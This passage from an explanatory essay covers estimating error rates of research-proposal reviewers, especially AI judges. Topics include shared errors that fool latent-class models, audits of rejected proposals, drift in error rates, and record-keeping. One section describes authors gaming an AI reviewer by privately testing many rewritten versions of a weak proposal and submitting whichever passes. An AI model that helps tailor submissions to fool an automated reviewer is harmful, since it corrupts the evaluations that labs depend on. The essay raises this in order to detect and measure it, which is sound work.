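Shared misconceptions are a worse problem. Suppose three reviewers judge proposals only by whether they look convincing. Each independently approves 90% of the convincing proposals and 10% of the others. Of 1,000 proposals, 200 look convincing and 60 of those work, while 40 of the remaining 800 work.

| | Latent-class estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 58% |
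| Specificity | 90% | 78% |

The method has measured how well reviewers detect convincing proposals. Its model fits the verdicts perfectly, so neither more proposals nor a better statistical test would reveal the mistake.

Researchers can add terms for shared errors, but the data may then contain too little information for a unique answer (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021, *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*). The method may also add little to a simple vote. On the four datasets in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Dawid–Skene ranged from 1.3 percentage points less accurate than a majority vote of the AI judges to 0.8 points more accurate.

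More accurate judges don't necessarily solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested leading models from three companies, each correct on 91% to 93% of one set of comparisons. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The paper recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find shared errors. A lab's trusted examples are its completed trials, including the audited rejects.

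### When the proposals change

Even well-measured error rates go out of date because applicants learn which phrases and experiments reviewers like. Applicants may also stop submitting ideas in fields where a lab always rejects proposals, and an audit of rejected proposals can't find techniques that were never submitted.

AI makes it easier to tailor proposals to a reviewer. If an AI system wrote ten versions of the same dud and B judged each one independently, at least one would pass 40% of the time, the same as A's false-positive rate. B's verdicts on similar versions would tend to agree, so the real figure would be lower. But an author with access to the same AI reviewer could test hundreds of versions in private and submit only the best.

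Suppose that B's approval rate rises from 9.5% to 14%. The base rate may have doubled to 20%, or applicants may have learned to make ineffective techniques look good, doubling B's false-positive rate to 10%. A standard formula estimates the base rate from the approval rate and the reviewer's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. If the lab used B's old error rates in this formula, it would conclude that the base rate had doubled even if only the false-positive rate had changed. The lab can distinguish the two explanations by testing the approved techniques, since about 71% would work in the first case and 36% in the second. A fall in B's sensitivity is harder to notice, because the working techniques it misses are rejected and never tested.

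*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an AI judge's error rates can depend on what it reads, so rates measured on one AI agent's work may not apply to another's. It proposes continuously auditing a random sample and tracking the results with a *confidence sequence*, a margin of error that stays valid however often someone checks it. An ordinary 95% interval would eventually raise a false alarm if a lab checked it every week. The proposal still needs testing on live AI judges.

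### What to record and when to measure again

For every decision, including quick rejections, a lab should record:

- the proposal as the reviewer saw it, with its field, date and any earlier versions;
- each reviewer's verdict and score before discussion, plus the model version and prompt for an AI reviewer;
- anything the reviewer knew that wasn't in the proposal;
- the probability that the proposal would get a trial, which is 1 for approvals if the lab tests them all and the audit rate for rejects;
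- the reference standard, fixed in advance, and the result of every trial, including repeats.

Quick rejections are easy to leave out. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* reports that a single journal editor often makes them after reading little more than the title and abstract, and that editors who screen the same submissions agree only modestly. A paper's field matters because reviewers may undervalue some topics more than others. In Huang's data, papers on safe reinforcement learning ranked about 9 percentile points higher for later influence than for review scores, while papers on text-to-video generation ranked 27 points lower.

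The lab should measure error rates again whenever it changes an AI reviewer's model or prompt, opens a call to new applicants, or finds that the approval rate or trial success rate has shifted by more than chance would explain. To check whether an AI reviewer has changed, the lab can inexpensively rerun it on old proposals with known results, ideally ones it can't have seen in training. Different verdicts mean the reviewer has changed; otherwise, the new proposals are the more likely cause of a shift in either rate.

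One round of audits is too imprecise to detect a gradual change in a reviewer's sensitivity. If B's sensitivity fell from 50% to 35%, a 10% audit would find six or seven working techniques instead of five. The lab should add up the results of several rounds, starting a new count whenever it replaces the reviewer.
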